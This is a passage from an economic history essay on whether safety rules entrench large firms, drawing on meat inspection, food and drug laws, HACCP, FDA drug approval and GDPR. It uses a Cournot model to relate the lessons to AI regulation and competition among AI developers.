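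The estimate looks far too high. Farrington writes that fat cattle yield about 60 percent of their live weight as meat, so a thousand-pound steer gives 600 pounds. An extra three to five cents a pound would add $18 to $30 per steer. With 7.6 million cattle slaughtered under inspection in 1907, even the lower figure implies about $137 million a year on beef alone. Taxpayers spent only $2.16 million on the whole inspection service in its first year, and the packers themselves put their condemnation losses before the law at $1 million a year. Rebuilding was expensive, but it can't plausibly account for the rest of the $137 million every year.

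A law can raise prices by more than it costs to obey if it removes competitors. If the meat law did this, the surviving packers should have made enormous profits. According to Newman, Armour & Co.'s profits rose from 6 percent of the firm's net worth in 1906 to a little over 9 percent in 1910. That increase is substantial, but 1906 was the year of *The Jungle*, when frightened customers were buying less meat, so profits were likely to recover somewhat even if competition had not weakened.

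Meat prices also rose for other reasons. In March 1910 the Secretary of Agriculture, James Wilson, said food production was growing more slowly than the population, according to a newspaper report headed *Meat Boycott*. Wilson's department ran the inspections, so he too had a motive to blame something else. But the slaughter records for that year support his explanation. Inspected plants killed 27.7 million hogs in the year to June 1910, down 22 percent from 35.4 million the year before. A law passed in 1906 is unlikely to have caused such a sudden shortage. Stricter inspection probably added something to the price of meat, but nothing close to a quarter of it.

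### The large packers' share

The large packers' share of federally inspected slaughter was 60 percent in 1908, 69 percent in 1919 and 58 percent in 1929. Newman attributes part of the rise to the law, but the series starts two years after the law passed, so it can't show what the law changed at first. An earlier federal investigation had put the packers' share of the nation's beef at 45 to 50 percent. That total included beef that wasn't federally inspected and left out pork and mutton, so comparing this share with the 60 percent of 1908 would make a change in definition look like growth.

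The First World War explains some of the later increase, though how much is unclear. Newman reports that exports rose from $68 million in 1914 to $198 million in 1916 and $698 million in 1919. He argues that the war multiplied what the packers gained from the law, because demand soared while the law held back their rivals. But large firms with export experience would have been well placed to win such orders even without the law. Federal investigators put the five largest packers' share of interstate slaughter at about 70 percent in 1916, so most of the rise seems to have come before the United States entered the war. By then, European orders, the law, mergers and ordinary growth could all have contributed.

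Chicago's main advantages also long predated the 1906 law, and its packers were already using them to take trade from local slaughterhouses before the 1891 act. The big plants saved on freight and could sell nearly every part of an animal. Using figures from a 1905 packing manual, Farrington calculates that the offal from one steer, including tallow, was worth $11.05, or about 14 percent of the price of the live animal. Small slaughterers lost much of that value. They also damaged more hides, and tanners paid them up to a cent a pound less. These differences were much larger than the eight cents a head that the Senate's inspection fee would have cost.

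J. Ogden Armour made the same point to federal investigators. He said that small-town butchers could sometimes buy local cattle so cheaply that the large packers could barely compete, but that when both bought in the same market, his firm could use its by-products to undersell them. Armour had an interest in crediting efficiency instead of market power, but Farrington's figures support his account.

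In 1916, the five largest packers had 82 percent of interstate cattle slaughter but only 61 percent of hog slaughter. Refrigerated distribution explains this difference better than federal inspection, which covered both animals. Fresh beef had to stay cold on its way from Chicago, while a small packer could cure pork with salt.

The large packers lost ground after 1919. A 1920 consent decree, a court settlement with the government, barred them from owning stockyards, selling meat at retail and using their distribution networks for other goods (Lauck 1998, *Competition in the Grain Belt Meatpacking Sector after World War II*). The Federal Trade Commission (1920) had devoted a volume of its investigation to their produce and grocery business. But the packers fought the decree in court for over a decade, and the Supreme Court ordered them to comply only in 1932. The decree therefore explains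 little of their decline by 1929.

Newman gives more weight to the depression of 1920–21 and to technology. Exports fell to $157 million in 1921, and Armour lost 15 percent of its net worth that year. Refrigerated trucks then made it practical to slaughter animals closer to farms, and grocery stores began buying directly from small packers. After the Second World War, Lauck writes, most of the old leading firms failed or sold out, while new companies opened plants closer to the cattle. Federal inspection remained in force throughout.

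The inspection law probably put some small interstate packers at a disadvantage in its early years, especially those with old buildings, and it may have kept the large firms' share higher than it would otherwise have been. But it did not give the large firms a lasting hold on the industry. Their share was slightly lower in 1929 than in 1908, and newcomers could still enter and outcompete them.

### Butchers outside the law

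Many small firms never had to comply with the law. It did not cover slaughterhouses that sold only within one state, and it exempted farmers who slaughtered on the farm and retail butchers who supplied their own customers.

Farrington estimates that local butchers killed about 26 million animals without federal inspection in 1907. He started with the total slaughtered that year and subtracted animals killed under inspection, on farms or after export, so an error in any of those figures would affect his estimate. By his numbers, uninspected butchers handled about 39 percent of the cattle and 43 percent of the sheep slaughtered off the farm, but only 24 percent of the hogs.

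The exemption gave small firms an advantage over large ones. Small firms paid for no federally required alterations and lost no animals to federal inspectors. One butcher told an investigator that he and others used an uninspected slaughterhouse because inspectors would condemn their sick cattle. Asked what happened to such animals there, he laughed and said, "What do they all do with them?" Customers bore the risk of eating meat from those animals.

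Conditions in many of these places were dreadful. Indiana's board of health checked 327 slaughterhouses without federal inspection, and only 23 met the state's standards. In one large eastern city, three inspectors, all former butchers, oversaw 275 such slaughterhouses, which killed nearly two million animals a year. In another city, the only inspector had been a hotel porter. Farrington chose his examples to argue for more inspection, but the Indiana survey covered more than a few bad cases.

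He proposed letting small butchers share a large plant. German towns already owned more than 600 slaughterhouses. A shared plant would need fewer inspectors, and butchers could split the cost of refrigeration and sell the by-products they were throwing away. He warned that without something like this, the large packers would probably end up controlling the meat supply. He thought meat could be made cleaner without driving out small butchers, provided that they did not each have to buy their own equipment.

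### Disease and dirt

The clearest improvement was in the plants, where inspectors could now insist on clean rooms and equipment. Newman himself accepts that regulation improved the quality of meat.

The number of people the law saved from illness is much less certain. Records of condemned meat show what inspectors removed, but not how many customers it would have sickened. Some owners also sent their worst animals to uninspected plants, as the butcher's answer suggests, so part of the danger moved there. On the day Roosevelt signed the law, the government stopped checking pork under a microscope for the worms that cause trichinosis, so a federal stamp did not mean that pork was safe to eat raw.

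The decline of tuberculosis in cattle is better evidence for inspection, although this benefit came later and less directly. Inspectors' condemnations gave packers a reason to want healthier herds. In the late 1910s Thomas Wilson, who had spoken for the large packers in 1906, led a campaign for the government to destroy infected cattle on farms and ranches. Newman, drawing partly on Olmstead and Rhode's history, reports that the program compensated owners with public money and reduced the disease in the 1920s and 1930s. He also points out that it shifted the packers' losses to farmers and taxpayers. Removing sick cattle from farms protected people who bought meat from uninspected butchers too.

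Newman replies that people could have had much of this protection without federal inspection. Thorough cooking kills the parasites that cause trichinosis and the germs that cause tuberculosis, and most Americans cooked their meat. He quotes health officials and a 1902 sanitation textbook to show that experts already knew this. He also argues that home freezers would have made diseased meat less dangerous, and that trucks would have brought slaughterhouses closer to ranches, where private buyers could detect outbreaks more cheaply.

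The cooking argument is strong, particularly for fresh meat, but it relies on every household cooking meat thoroughly. The bureau found that some people kept eating raw pork products despite its warnings. From the mid-1910s, the bureau required inspected plants to heat, freeze or cure such products in ways that killed the worms. Cooking also could not remove chemical preservatives or prevent old canned meat from being relabelled.

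Newman's argument about technology is weaker because, by his own account, refrigerated trucks and household refrigeration spread mainly after 1920, too late to help people buying sausage in 1907. He also assumes that packers would have used the cheaper detection to keep sick animals off the market. The large packers' secret sales of condemned meat in the 1890s give reason to doubt that.

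## The 1906 food and drug law and later meat rules

The meat law probably hurt some small packers without giving the large ones a lasting hold on the trade. One case could be a fluke, but three other rules offer a rough check: the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a 1967 law that extended federal standards to meat plants selling only within one state, and the Department of Agriculture's 1996 rule on bacteria in meat and poultry. The evidence is best for the 1996 rule, because by then economists could follow individual plants.

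### Whiskey, butter and baking powder

Food companies fought over pure food bills for sixteen years, but mostly not as large firms against small ones. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, describe a series of trade wars between the makers of an established product and the makers of a cheaper substitute. (This is the same Libecap who traced the 1891 inspection act to fear of the packers.)

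Distillers of straight whiskey, in Kentucky and three other states, were losing customers to cheaper blended whiskey from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. Some bills would have made blenders label their whiskey as a mixture and disclose its contents. The blenders organized to stop those bills because they feared for their trade secrets. Makers of baking powder from cream of tartar wanted wording that would hurt cheaper powder made with alum. Hog producers wanted action against lard mixed with cottonseed oil, and the cottonseed producers' allies in the House killed that bill in 1892. Food makers who used preservatives worried that regulators would single them out. Doctors wanted curbs on patent medicines, which often contained alcohol or opiates and competed with doctors.

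A labeling rule affects companies according to what they sell rather than their size. Labels cost very little to print, so the losses come from customers who read them and buy something else. If a law makes blenders print "blended" on the bottle and a fifth of their customers switch to straight whiskey, every blender loses about a fifth of its sales, whether it fills a hundred barrels a year or a hundred thousand. Small distillers of straight whiskey can gain along with large ones. By contrast, a rule that requires companies to rebuild their slaughterhouses favors big plants, which can spread the expense over more meat.

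A rule can favor one product over another and also favor large firms over small ones. In 1886 Congress, acting mainly for dairy farmers, taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged each manufacturer another $600 a year. The tax per pound put all margarine at a disadvantage to butter. The $600 added another two cents a pound for a firm making 30,000 pounds a year, but only a fiftieth of a cent for one making 3 million. An AI rule that was stricter for models with downloadable weights could similarly put them at a disadvantage to other models, while its fixed costs weighed most on small developers of both kinds.

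Large firms selling in many states wanted a single federal law to replace differing state laws. The director of a Chicago wholesaler complained to Congress about needing "a lawyer for each State".

### Two votes in the Senate

Law and Libecap tested these accounts against two Senate votes, one in March 1903 on whether to consider a bill much like the eventual law, and one in February 1906 on the law itself. The share of senators voting yes rose from 32 percent to 71 percent. For each vote, Law and Libecap estimated how a senator's choice varied with the industries and reform groups in the senator's state, allowing for party and ideology.

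In 1903 senators from straight-whiskey states were about 42 percentage points more likely to vote yes than otherwise similar senators. Senators from states with blended whiskey or a large patent medicine industry were less likely to vote yes. By 1906 the straight-whiskey effect was almost unchanged, at 39 points, but the other two industries no longer had a statistically detectable effect. Senators from states where the Woman's Christian Temperance Union was strong had become more likely to vote yes.

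Law and Libecap give journalists much of the credit for the 1906 law. From October 1905, Samuel Hopkins Adams attacked patent medicines in Collier's magazine, which made voting against the bill harder to defend. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, helped Adams gather material. Wiley had an interest in the law's passing because his bureau would enforce it. Law and Libecap conclude that producers, reformers, officials and the press all contributed, and that the producers had mostly blocked one another until the scandal broke.

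The statistical evidence is a little weak because only three states count as blended-whiskey states and four as straight-whiskey states, and because the 1903 vote was procedural. Comparing two votes also can't separate the effect of the journalism from that of other changes over those three years. But the results fit the bills' history.

### What the food law's backers got

The producers who had hoped to gain did so only briefly, if at all. Law and Libecap cite Donna Wood's 1986 book *The Strategic Uses of Public Policy* for the idea that firms sought food regulation to raise their rivals' costs, which describes the lobbying well. For early enforcement, they rely on Clayton Coppin and Jack High's 1999 book *The Politics of Purity*, according to which Wiley tried to favor straight whiskey and foods without preservatives. But his decisions caused so much controversy that he resigned, and the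 career officials who followed him had no close ties to those industries.

The bureau was also small and had trouble winning in court, so it often relied on certifying products and advising firms on quality. This help improved many foods and created few barriers to new companies. The firms that benefited were not the ones that had lobbied for the law. Reformers were disappointed too, because a 1912 amendment required the bureau to prove fraud to convict sellers of patent medicines, and it rarely could.

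Law and Libecap acknowledge that few scholars had measured the law's effect on food and drug markets. They conclude from the history of its enforcement, without figures on sales or market share, that its backers did not gain. Still, that history is a reason not to infer entrenchment from lobbying. The straight-whiskey distillers helped shape the bill and had a sympathetic regulator, but they lost their advantage when he left.

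### Local plants after 1967

The Wholesome Meat Act of 1967 ended most of the exemption local butchers had held since 1906. In 1963, a study ordered by Congress had found that few states had strong inspection programs. The act required state programs to be "at least equal to" the federal one. According to *Implications of the 1967 Federal Meat Inspection Act*, which gives the Department of Agriculture's view, states had until 1970 to comply, and the federal government would pay up to half the cost of their programs. Meat from state-inspected plants still could not cross state lines.

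The large packers had been under federal inspection for sixty years, so most of the new expense fell on their local competitors. In 1971 the Small Business Administration told a Senate committee that the act was arguably as much of a disaster for many small firms as a hurricane. Kennedy (2015) quotes the agency's report at length in *The Wholesome Meat Act of 1967*. Plants that fell short of the standards said they needed $278.6 million for improvements and could not obtain $132.2 million of it. The agency expected about a third of these plants to close unless they got federal loans.

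That forecast was alarming for the owners, but the closures would not have transformed the industry. Plants selling only within one state produced at most 20 to 25 percent of the country's meat, and slightly under half of those plants fell short of the standards. If a third of the substandard plants had closed, and they were of average size, the industry would have lost 3 or 4 percent of its output. The figures on need also came from owners who knew that Congress was considering loans for them.

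Many plants seem to have moved from state to federal inspection instead of closing. Ollinger and Mueller (2003), in *Managing for Safer Food*, a study for the Department of Agriculture, report that the number of state-inspected meat and poultry plants fell by about 30 percent, to 5,219, while the number under federal inspection rose by about 50 percent, to 7,093, between 1972 and 1976. Those figures imply a loss of about 2,200 state-inspected plants and a gain of about 2,400 federally inspected ones. New plants account for part of the gain, so a good many plants may have closed, but not enough to amount to a collapse. Baker (1976), in *Federally Inspected Livestock Slaughter by Size and Type of Plant*, found that the slaughter plants joining the federal system after the act were mostly small ones converting from state inspection. The number of slaughter firms then fell in 1973, for reasons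 Baker could not determine.

Hopkins (1972), in *The Wholesome meat act and the Tennessee livestock-meat industry*, found that every plant surveyed had made improvements. Four plants studied in detail had each spent between about $60,000 and $99,000, a lot of money for a small business at the time. Yet the number of slaughter plants in Tennessee fell only slightly, the number of processing plants rose slightly, and Hopkins found "no major exodus". Some owners may have borrowed to comply and failed after the study ended.

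Kennedy, a lawyer who then led a group defending small farms, blames the 1967 act for a much longer decline, from nearly 10,000 slaughterhouses in 1967 to fewer than 3,000 in recent years. But the industry also changed in other ways over that period. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, slaughter plants began in the 1970s to take over the cutting of carcasses from butchers and retailers and to ship the meat in boxes. Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports decline in slaughter facility numbers* (2016) shows that the number of federally inspected slaughter plants fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2016, and the number of all others by 42 percent. The act may have contributed to both declines, since state plants had to meet equivalent standards, but a one-time upgrade around 1970 is a poor explanation for closures in the 1990s.

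### The 1996 rule and plant closures

In 1992 and 1993 four children died in an outbreak of *E. coli* from hamburgers at the Jack in the Box restaurant chain. Inspectors could not detect the bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses. A 1996 federal rule therefore required every plant to write a plan based on Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Each plant has to identify the steps at which its meat could become unsafe, set limits for those steps, such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitor the limits and keep records. The rule also required written sanitation procedures and testing for bacteria.

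Small plants predicted that the rule would ruin them. Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002) checked this in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, using records of 920 federally inspected plants that slaughtered at least one animal a week in 1996. By early 2000, 164 of them had closed or stopped slaughtering. The table gives the shares of plants that left and entered before and during the rule's introduction. "Very small" means fewer than 10 employees or under $2.5 million in sales, and "large" means 500 employees or more.

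| Plant size | Left, 1993–96 | Left, 1996–2000 | Entered, 1993–96 | Entered, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Small | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| All | 13.1% | 17.8% | 7.7% | 10.3% |

Very small plants left at a higher rate than before, but new ones also entered at a higher rate, which is unexpected if the rule shut out small firms. Muth and colleagues think the strong economy attracted the new plants. The second period may be somewhat longer than the first, but even if it was a full year longer, the yearly exit rate for very small plants rose from about 4.2 to 5 percent, while the rate for small plants fell. Some of the apparent closures may be plants that switched to state inspection.

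Muth and colleagues then compared plants while holding constant their age, region, local wages and other characteristics. The chance of leaving was 35 percentage points higher for very small plants than for large ones, and 55 points higher for small plants. The raw gaps in the table are far smaller, at 18 and 15 points. Only one large plant left in the whole period, so there was little to compare the smaller plants with. The direction is believable, but small plants had also left more often than large ones before the rule.

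The timing of the exits is also odd, because most of the very small plants that left did so before they had to have a HACCP plan. That requirement reached them only in January 2000, about when the count ended, although the sanitation procedures and *E. coli* tests had applied to them since 1997. Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007) studied a longer period in a follow-up, *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation...*, and found that small and very small meat plants were more likely to leave during the phase-in than before it, but less likely afterward. Perhaps some owners who were already thinking of retiring or selling decided not to adopt the new system. If so, the rule mainly hastened closures that would have happened anyway. The study found little effect on small poultry plants during the phase-in and possibly some effect later.

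A Cato Institute article blames tighter rules for a 42 percent drop in the number of cattle slaughter plants between 1996 and 2003. Muth and colleagues counted a much smaller fall of 7.5 percent in plants slaughtering any kind of livestock between 1996 and early 2000, after a 5 percent fall in the previous three years. The larger figure probably reflects a different way of counting, or plants that stopped killing cattle but stayed open.

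### Cents per pound

Before the rule took effect, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the Department of Agriculture branch that enforces it, forecast that it would cost about 0.12 cents per pound. Economists later estimated that the cost was considerably higher.

John Antle's *No Such Thing as a Free Safe Lunch* (2000) used census data on individual plants to estimate how production costs rise with safety. The estimated increase depends heavily on how safe the meat already was. Ollinger and Mueller instead measured what plants had spent on older sanitation tasks and scaled that figure up, because an earlier contractor had estimated that HACCP tasks cost 1.9 times as much as the older ones. They also cite a survey by Boland and colleagues of 50 small plants in the Great Plains.

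| Estimate | Cents per pound | Large plants against small |
|---|---|---|
| FSIS forecast | 0.12 | No separate figures |
| Antle, if meat was already 90% safe | 0.3 to 1.9 | About equal, except for the smallest plants |
| Antle, if meat was only 50% safe | Up to 17 | About equal, except for the smallest plants |
| Boland and colleagues | About 0.9 | Small plants only |
| Ollinger and Mueller | Beef 1.2, pork 0.7, poultry 0.4 | Large plants favored at first, probably not in the long run |

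Ollinger and Mueller's average is about 1.1 percent of a plant's total costs. Those costs include the price of animals, which plants can do little about. As a share of the costs plants do control, the average is between 2.2 and 5.5 percent.

The finding that size makes little difference should be treated with some care because, as Muth and colleagues point out, Antle's data covered only the 175 largest meat plants, so his "smallest" plants were not very small. Ollinger and Mueller found no advantage for large plants in the older sanitation tasks, but they warn that HACCP involves more fixed costs, such as writing the plan. Muth and colleagues' interviews with plant managers, inspectors and others suggest that the smallest plants typically coped by giving an existing employee, often the owner, another hour of work a day, while some large plants hired as many as 20 quality control workers.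 Many smaller plants also dropped seasonal or ethnic products because each would have needed its own plan. This saved them money but lost them sales, which an estimate of cost per pound leaves out.

In a later national survey of plants, *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, Ollinger, Moore and Chandran (2004) found that the industry spent about $380 million a year on the rule between 1996 and 2000, plus $570 million in long-term investments. They expected little trouble for small plants with specialties such as cut-to-order beef, because those plants could raise prices by 2 or 3 cents a pound. But small plants selling ordinary meat had to match the prices of much larger competitors, and some of them would probably close.

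None of these cost studies measured whether the meat became cleaner. Ollinger and Mueller report that even the lowest official estimate of the health benefits, $1.9 billion a year, was about twice the industry's costs. But that estimate assumes the rule cut foodborne illness by 20 percent. If benefits rise in proportion to illness prevented, the benefits of a cut below about 10 percent would not have covered the costs. Antle thought the costs could plausibly exceed the official benefits. Kennedy cites a record number of recalls as evidence that meat is no safer, but recalls would have risen once FSIS started testing ground beef for the deadly *E. coli* strain, which it did only in the 1990s.

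### Help for small plants

The 1996 rule gave smaller plants more time to adopt HACCP. Large plants had until January 1998, small plants until January 1999 and very small plants until January 2000. The delay let small plants learn from others' mistakes, and FSIS also provided technical assistance. But a later deadline does not reduce the cost of writing a plan, and exits among very small plants still rose. Nobody can say how many more would have left under a single deadline, because no similar group of plants faced one.

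State inspection has probably done more. It let small plants stay with local inspectors, though for decades those plants could not sell across state lines. It also depends on state budgets, and seventeen states chose not to run a meat program after the 1967 act. The National Provisioner reported in 2010 that small plants tend to close when a state ends its program, because federal inspectors charge more for overtime and require costly upgrades. The magazine represents the industry, but its account is consistent with what happened in Tennessee, which passed its own inspection act and saw few closures.

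When California ended its meat inspection program in 1976, many plants survived because of the Talmadge-Aiken Act of 1962, according to Rosemary Mucklow, a former head of the National Meat Association. Under that act, state employees carry out federal inspections in places that are expensive for federal staff to reach, and the meat gets the federal stamp. *Interstate Meat Inspection*, from the National Association of State Departments of Agriculture, reports about 360 such plants in nine states. Small plants can therefore sell nationwide without a lower inspection standard.

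Congress also kept an exemption for custom processors, who slaughter animals for the animals' owners. They avoid continuous inspection but cannot sell the meat to the public, so the exemption doesn't help them compete with the packers.

Relief from overtime fees has a less encouraging history. From 1980, processing plants could stop paying for inspectors' overtime if they ran an approved quality control program. The program usually required at least one full-time quality control employee, who had to report to someone outside production. A plant with six workers could seldom spare a worker for this. Only about 5 percent of all plants ever joined.

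## How fixed compliance costs affect competition

Costs that did not shrink with a plant's size, such as rebuilding a killing floor or writing a safety plan, were the greatest threat to small meat plants. If a rule costs a firm R dollars a year and the firm sells q units that year, the cost per unit is R/q. For the yearly charge on margarine makers, R was $600.

To estimate how many competitors a market will lose, we need to know the total cost of being in the business as well as the compliance cost per unit. A $10 million testing program adds $10 per unit for a firm that sells a million units, but that would matter little to the firm if each unit sold for $5,000.

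### How many firms a market can hold

The Cournot model is a standard way to analyze how fixed costs affect competition. Several firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make while taking its rivals' output as given. The price falls as total output rises. In the simplest version demand is linear, so each extra unit lowers the price by the same amount. New firms enter as long as they can cover their costs.

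Let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how fast the price falls as output grows. Each unit costs c to make. Every firm also pays F, the ordinary fixed cost of doing business, plus the compliance cost R. Suppose there are n identical firms. We can find how many can survive in four steps.

1. Each firm expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit. This happens at q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)).
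2. At that output, the price exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1).
3. Multiplying the two gives each firm's earnings before fixed costs, (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²).
4. Entry stops when those earnings only just cover F + R. Rearranging gives:

n + 1 = (a − c) / √(b(F + R))

A purely fixed compliance cost changes only R, so it multiplies n + 1 by 1/√(1 + R/F). If R is 1 percent of F, n + 1 falls by about 0.5 percent. If R equals F, it falls by about 29 percent. The effect therefore depends on the ratio of R to F. A $10 million compliance cost adds only 1 percent to the cost of entering a $1 billion business, but it doubles the cost of entering one that takes $10 million.

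Suppose a product costs $40 to make, nobody would buy it at $100, the price falls by $1 for each million units sold, and F is $90 million a year. The formula gives n = 5.3, so the market can support five firms. The table compares a cheap rule with an expensive one.

| | No rule | R = $0.9 million | R = $90 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Price | $50 | $50 | $55 |
| Units sold per firm | 10 million | 10 million | 15 million |
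| Profit per firm | $10 million | $9.1 million | $45 million |

Under the cheap rule, every firm is slightly worse off. The expensive rule drives out two firms, and the three survivors earn more than four times as much as before, even though their fixed costs have doubled. Customers pay 10 percent more and buy 10 percent less.

The number of firms has to be whole, so a small compliance cost can occasionally have a large effect. If the fifth firm had been barely breaking even, the cheap rule would have pushed it out.

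### Delay, risk and unequal firms

The formula treats the firms as identical and assumes they pay a known cost out of current sales. Real challengers often have to pay before they have any sales, and have to borrow on worse terms than incumbents. If a challenger borrows $50 million for safety testing at 20 percent interest and repays it after two years, it owes $72 million. An incumbent borrowing at 5 percent owes about $55 million for the same tests.

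Delay also costs a company more when it has nothing else to sell. Chorniy and Bailey studied drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1999 and 2005. In categories where reviews took longer, companies had fewer drugs in development, about one fewer for every three extra months. Delay may not explain the whole difference, because some kinds of drug may be both harder to review and less attractive to develop.

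Uncertainty also favors large companies. If a company must pay for testing before it knows whether its product will succeed, and only one product in ten does, the revenue from each success has to cover ten rounds of tests. A large company can spread that risk over many products, but a small one may run out of money after two failures.

Firms also differ in efficiency. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) model this, with regulation that can raise both fixed costs and the cost of each unit. The least productive firms close, and the most productive can end up better off because they take over some of the customers. The simple formula therefore probably understates the harm to most challengers, though an unusually efficient one might survive.

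### When an incumbent gains from a rule

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) is the standard account of how a company can profit by raising its competitors' costs. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals fail. Raising rivals' costs is more believable because the large firm need not lose money first and can profit even if its rivals stay in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

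Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that accept whatever price the market sets. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. The expensive rule in the table passes this test. With two rivals gone and the other two making 15 million units each, a survivor could sell its old 10 million units at $60 instead of $50. Its average cost at that output would rise by $9, so it would gain $1 a unit even before it expanded. (The condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary. After a large enough change, a firm that fails the test might still come out ahead by selling more.)

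When a rule raises the small firms' cost of making one more unit, the price rises by only part of that increase. How much depends on three things: ε, the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises 1 percent; εₛ, the percentage by which small firms expand when the price rises 1 percent; and σ, the dominant firm's market share. If demand itself doesn't change, then for small changes:

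price rise = rise in small firms' unit cost / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)εₛ))

Suppose the elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, the small firms' elasticity of supply (εₛ) is 2, and the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market. A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' unit cost then raises the price by $4, so the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $4. If customers were four times as sensitive to price, the price would rise by only $1.50. It would also rise by $1.50 if ε were still 1 but the dominant firm had 90 percent of the market, because raising the small firms' costs would then have little effect on total supply.

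Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the theory of raising rivals' costs was about variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost doesn't change what it costs to make one more unit, so a rival that pays it and stays in business will compete just as hard, and the price won't move. The incumbent gains only if some rival leaves or decides not to enter. Critics of AI safety rules therefore need to show that a duty would make a challenger give up, delay or scale back, not just that it would cost the challenger proportionally more than it costs Anthropic or OpenAI.

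Companies seem to understand the difference between fixed and variable costs. Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to classify more than 20,000 corporate lobbying reports by whether the company wanted stricter or looser rules. Companies at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than those at the 25th. The pattern was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. It also held after they accounted for companies that might support rules in order to shape them, advertise their quality or improve their reputation.

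Among firms of equal size, those with more money tied up in equipment tended to oppose regulation, because new rules might force them to rebuild. Frontier labs have valuable intellectual property, which is easy to adapt, but also huge commitments to data centers, so this finding does not clearly predict whether they would oppose regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger also found that more small firms closed in industries where regulation increased, but they say this doesn't prove that regulation caused the closures.

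### Drug approval after 1962

American drug regulation is the clearest case of safety rules favoring large firms. Starting in 1938, companies had to submit new drugs to the FDA for a safety review. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked and put clinical trials under federal control.

Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, counted the new prescription drugs that companies introduced before and after the change.

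| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Drug research might have become harder anyway, because companies had already made the easier discoveries. To separate this from the effect of regulation, Grabowski, Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas had compared the United States with the United Kingdom, where regulators were less strict. The cost of a new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States. They estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost.

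That is close to the case in which R equals F. The formula predicts a fall from 51 firms to about 36, but the actual number fell to 23. The formula is only a rough guide here because drug companies don't all sell the same product. But one would expect a larger fall, since research was also getting more expensive for other reasons, and companies faced long delays and many failed trials. Fewer than one in ten of the drugs that entered human testing after 1962 had reached the market.

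Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used British trends to isolate the FDA's effect, but separated American companies by research budget. The smaller companies suffered "devastating" losses in research productivity. The largest had only moderate losses, and they apparently gained overall because they faced less competition and sold more. This is strong evidence for the critics because it covers both the harm to small firms and the gain to large ones.

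Up to 1971, the four largest companies' share of new-drug sales doubled, but their share of all drug sales hardly changed. Only 76 new drugs appeared in the last period, so a few bestsellers could have shifted the new-drug share substantially. Some of the drugs the law kept off the market presumably didn't work, and blocking those was its purpose.

### Europe's privacy law and web vendors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began enforcing on 25 May 2018, shows a different way a rule can help large companies. Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, using software that made them look like a French user, and recorded each site's vendors.

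One week after enforcement began, the number of links between websites and vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Market concentration rose by 17 percent overall and by 25 percent in advertising.

The small vendors' customers dropped them, perhaps because a well-known vendor seemed like less of a legal risk, so even vendors that could afford to comply may have lost business. AI challengers could have the same problem if business customers assume that an established lab's models are more likely to satisfy a regulator. Independent testing might reduce this problem by giving an unknown company a way to prove it meets the standard. The federal stamp did something similar for small inspected packers after 1906.

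By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels overall, although advertising remained 6.3 percent more concentrated. This is weak evidence that the competitive effects of regulation wear off within months. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have resumed their earlier vendor use because they noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. The industry was also growing, and Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group to show how much it would have grown without the GDPR, so they are more confident in the short-run results.

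### Compliance costs across the economy

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their wage bills on compliance, which suggests that compliance costs are not mainly fixed. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each was related to regulation, then used government surveys of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on such tasks. The average was 1.3 to 3.3 percent, depending on how broadly they defined regulation.

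The share of the wage bill spent on compliance was highest in firms with about 500 employees. It was 47 percent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than in the largest, so the largest firms' share was about a quarter higher than the smallest firms'. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions for small firms, and the fall beyond 500 employees to large firms' ability to give the work to specialists. They found no sign that uneven enforcement mattered much. The Review of Financial Studies published the final version of the paper in April 2026.

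Their measure probably understates the burden on very small firms. It leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, whom a firm with ten employees is more likely to use than a compliance department, and it doesn't separately count the one-time cost of learning the rules. It also can't include companies that never started. Still, the pattern suggests that the AI company with the most to lose may be a mid-sized challenger that has just become large enough for the rules to apply but doesn't yet have enough revenue to spread the cost over.

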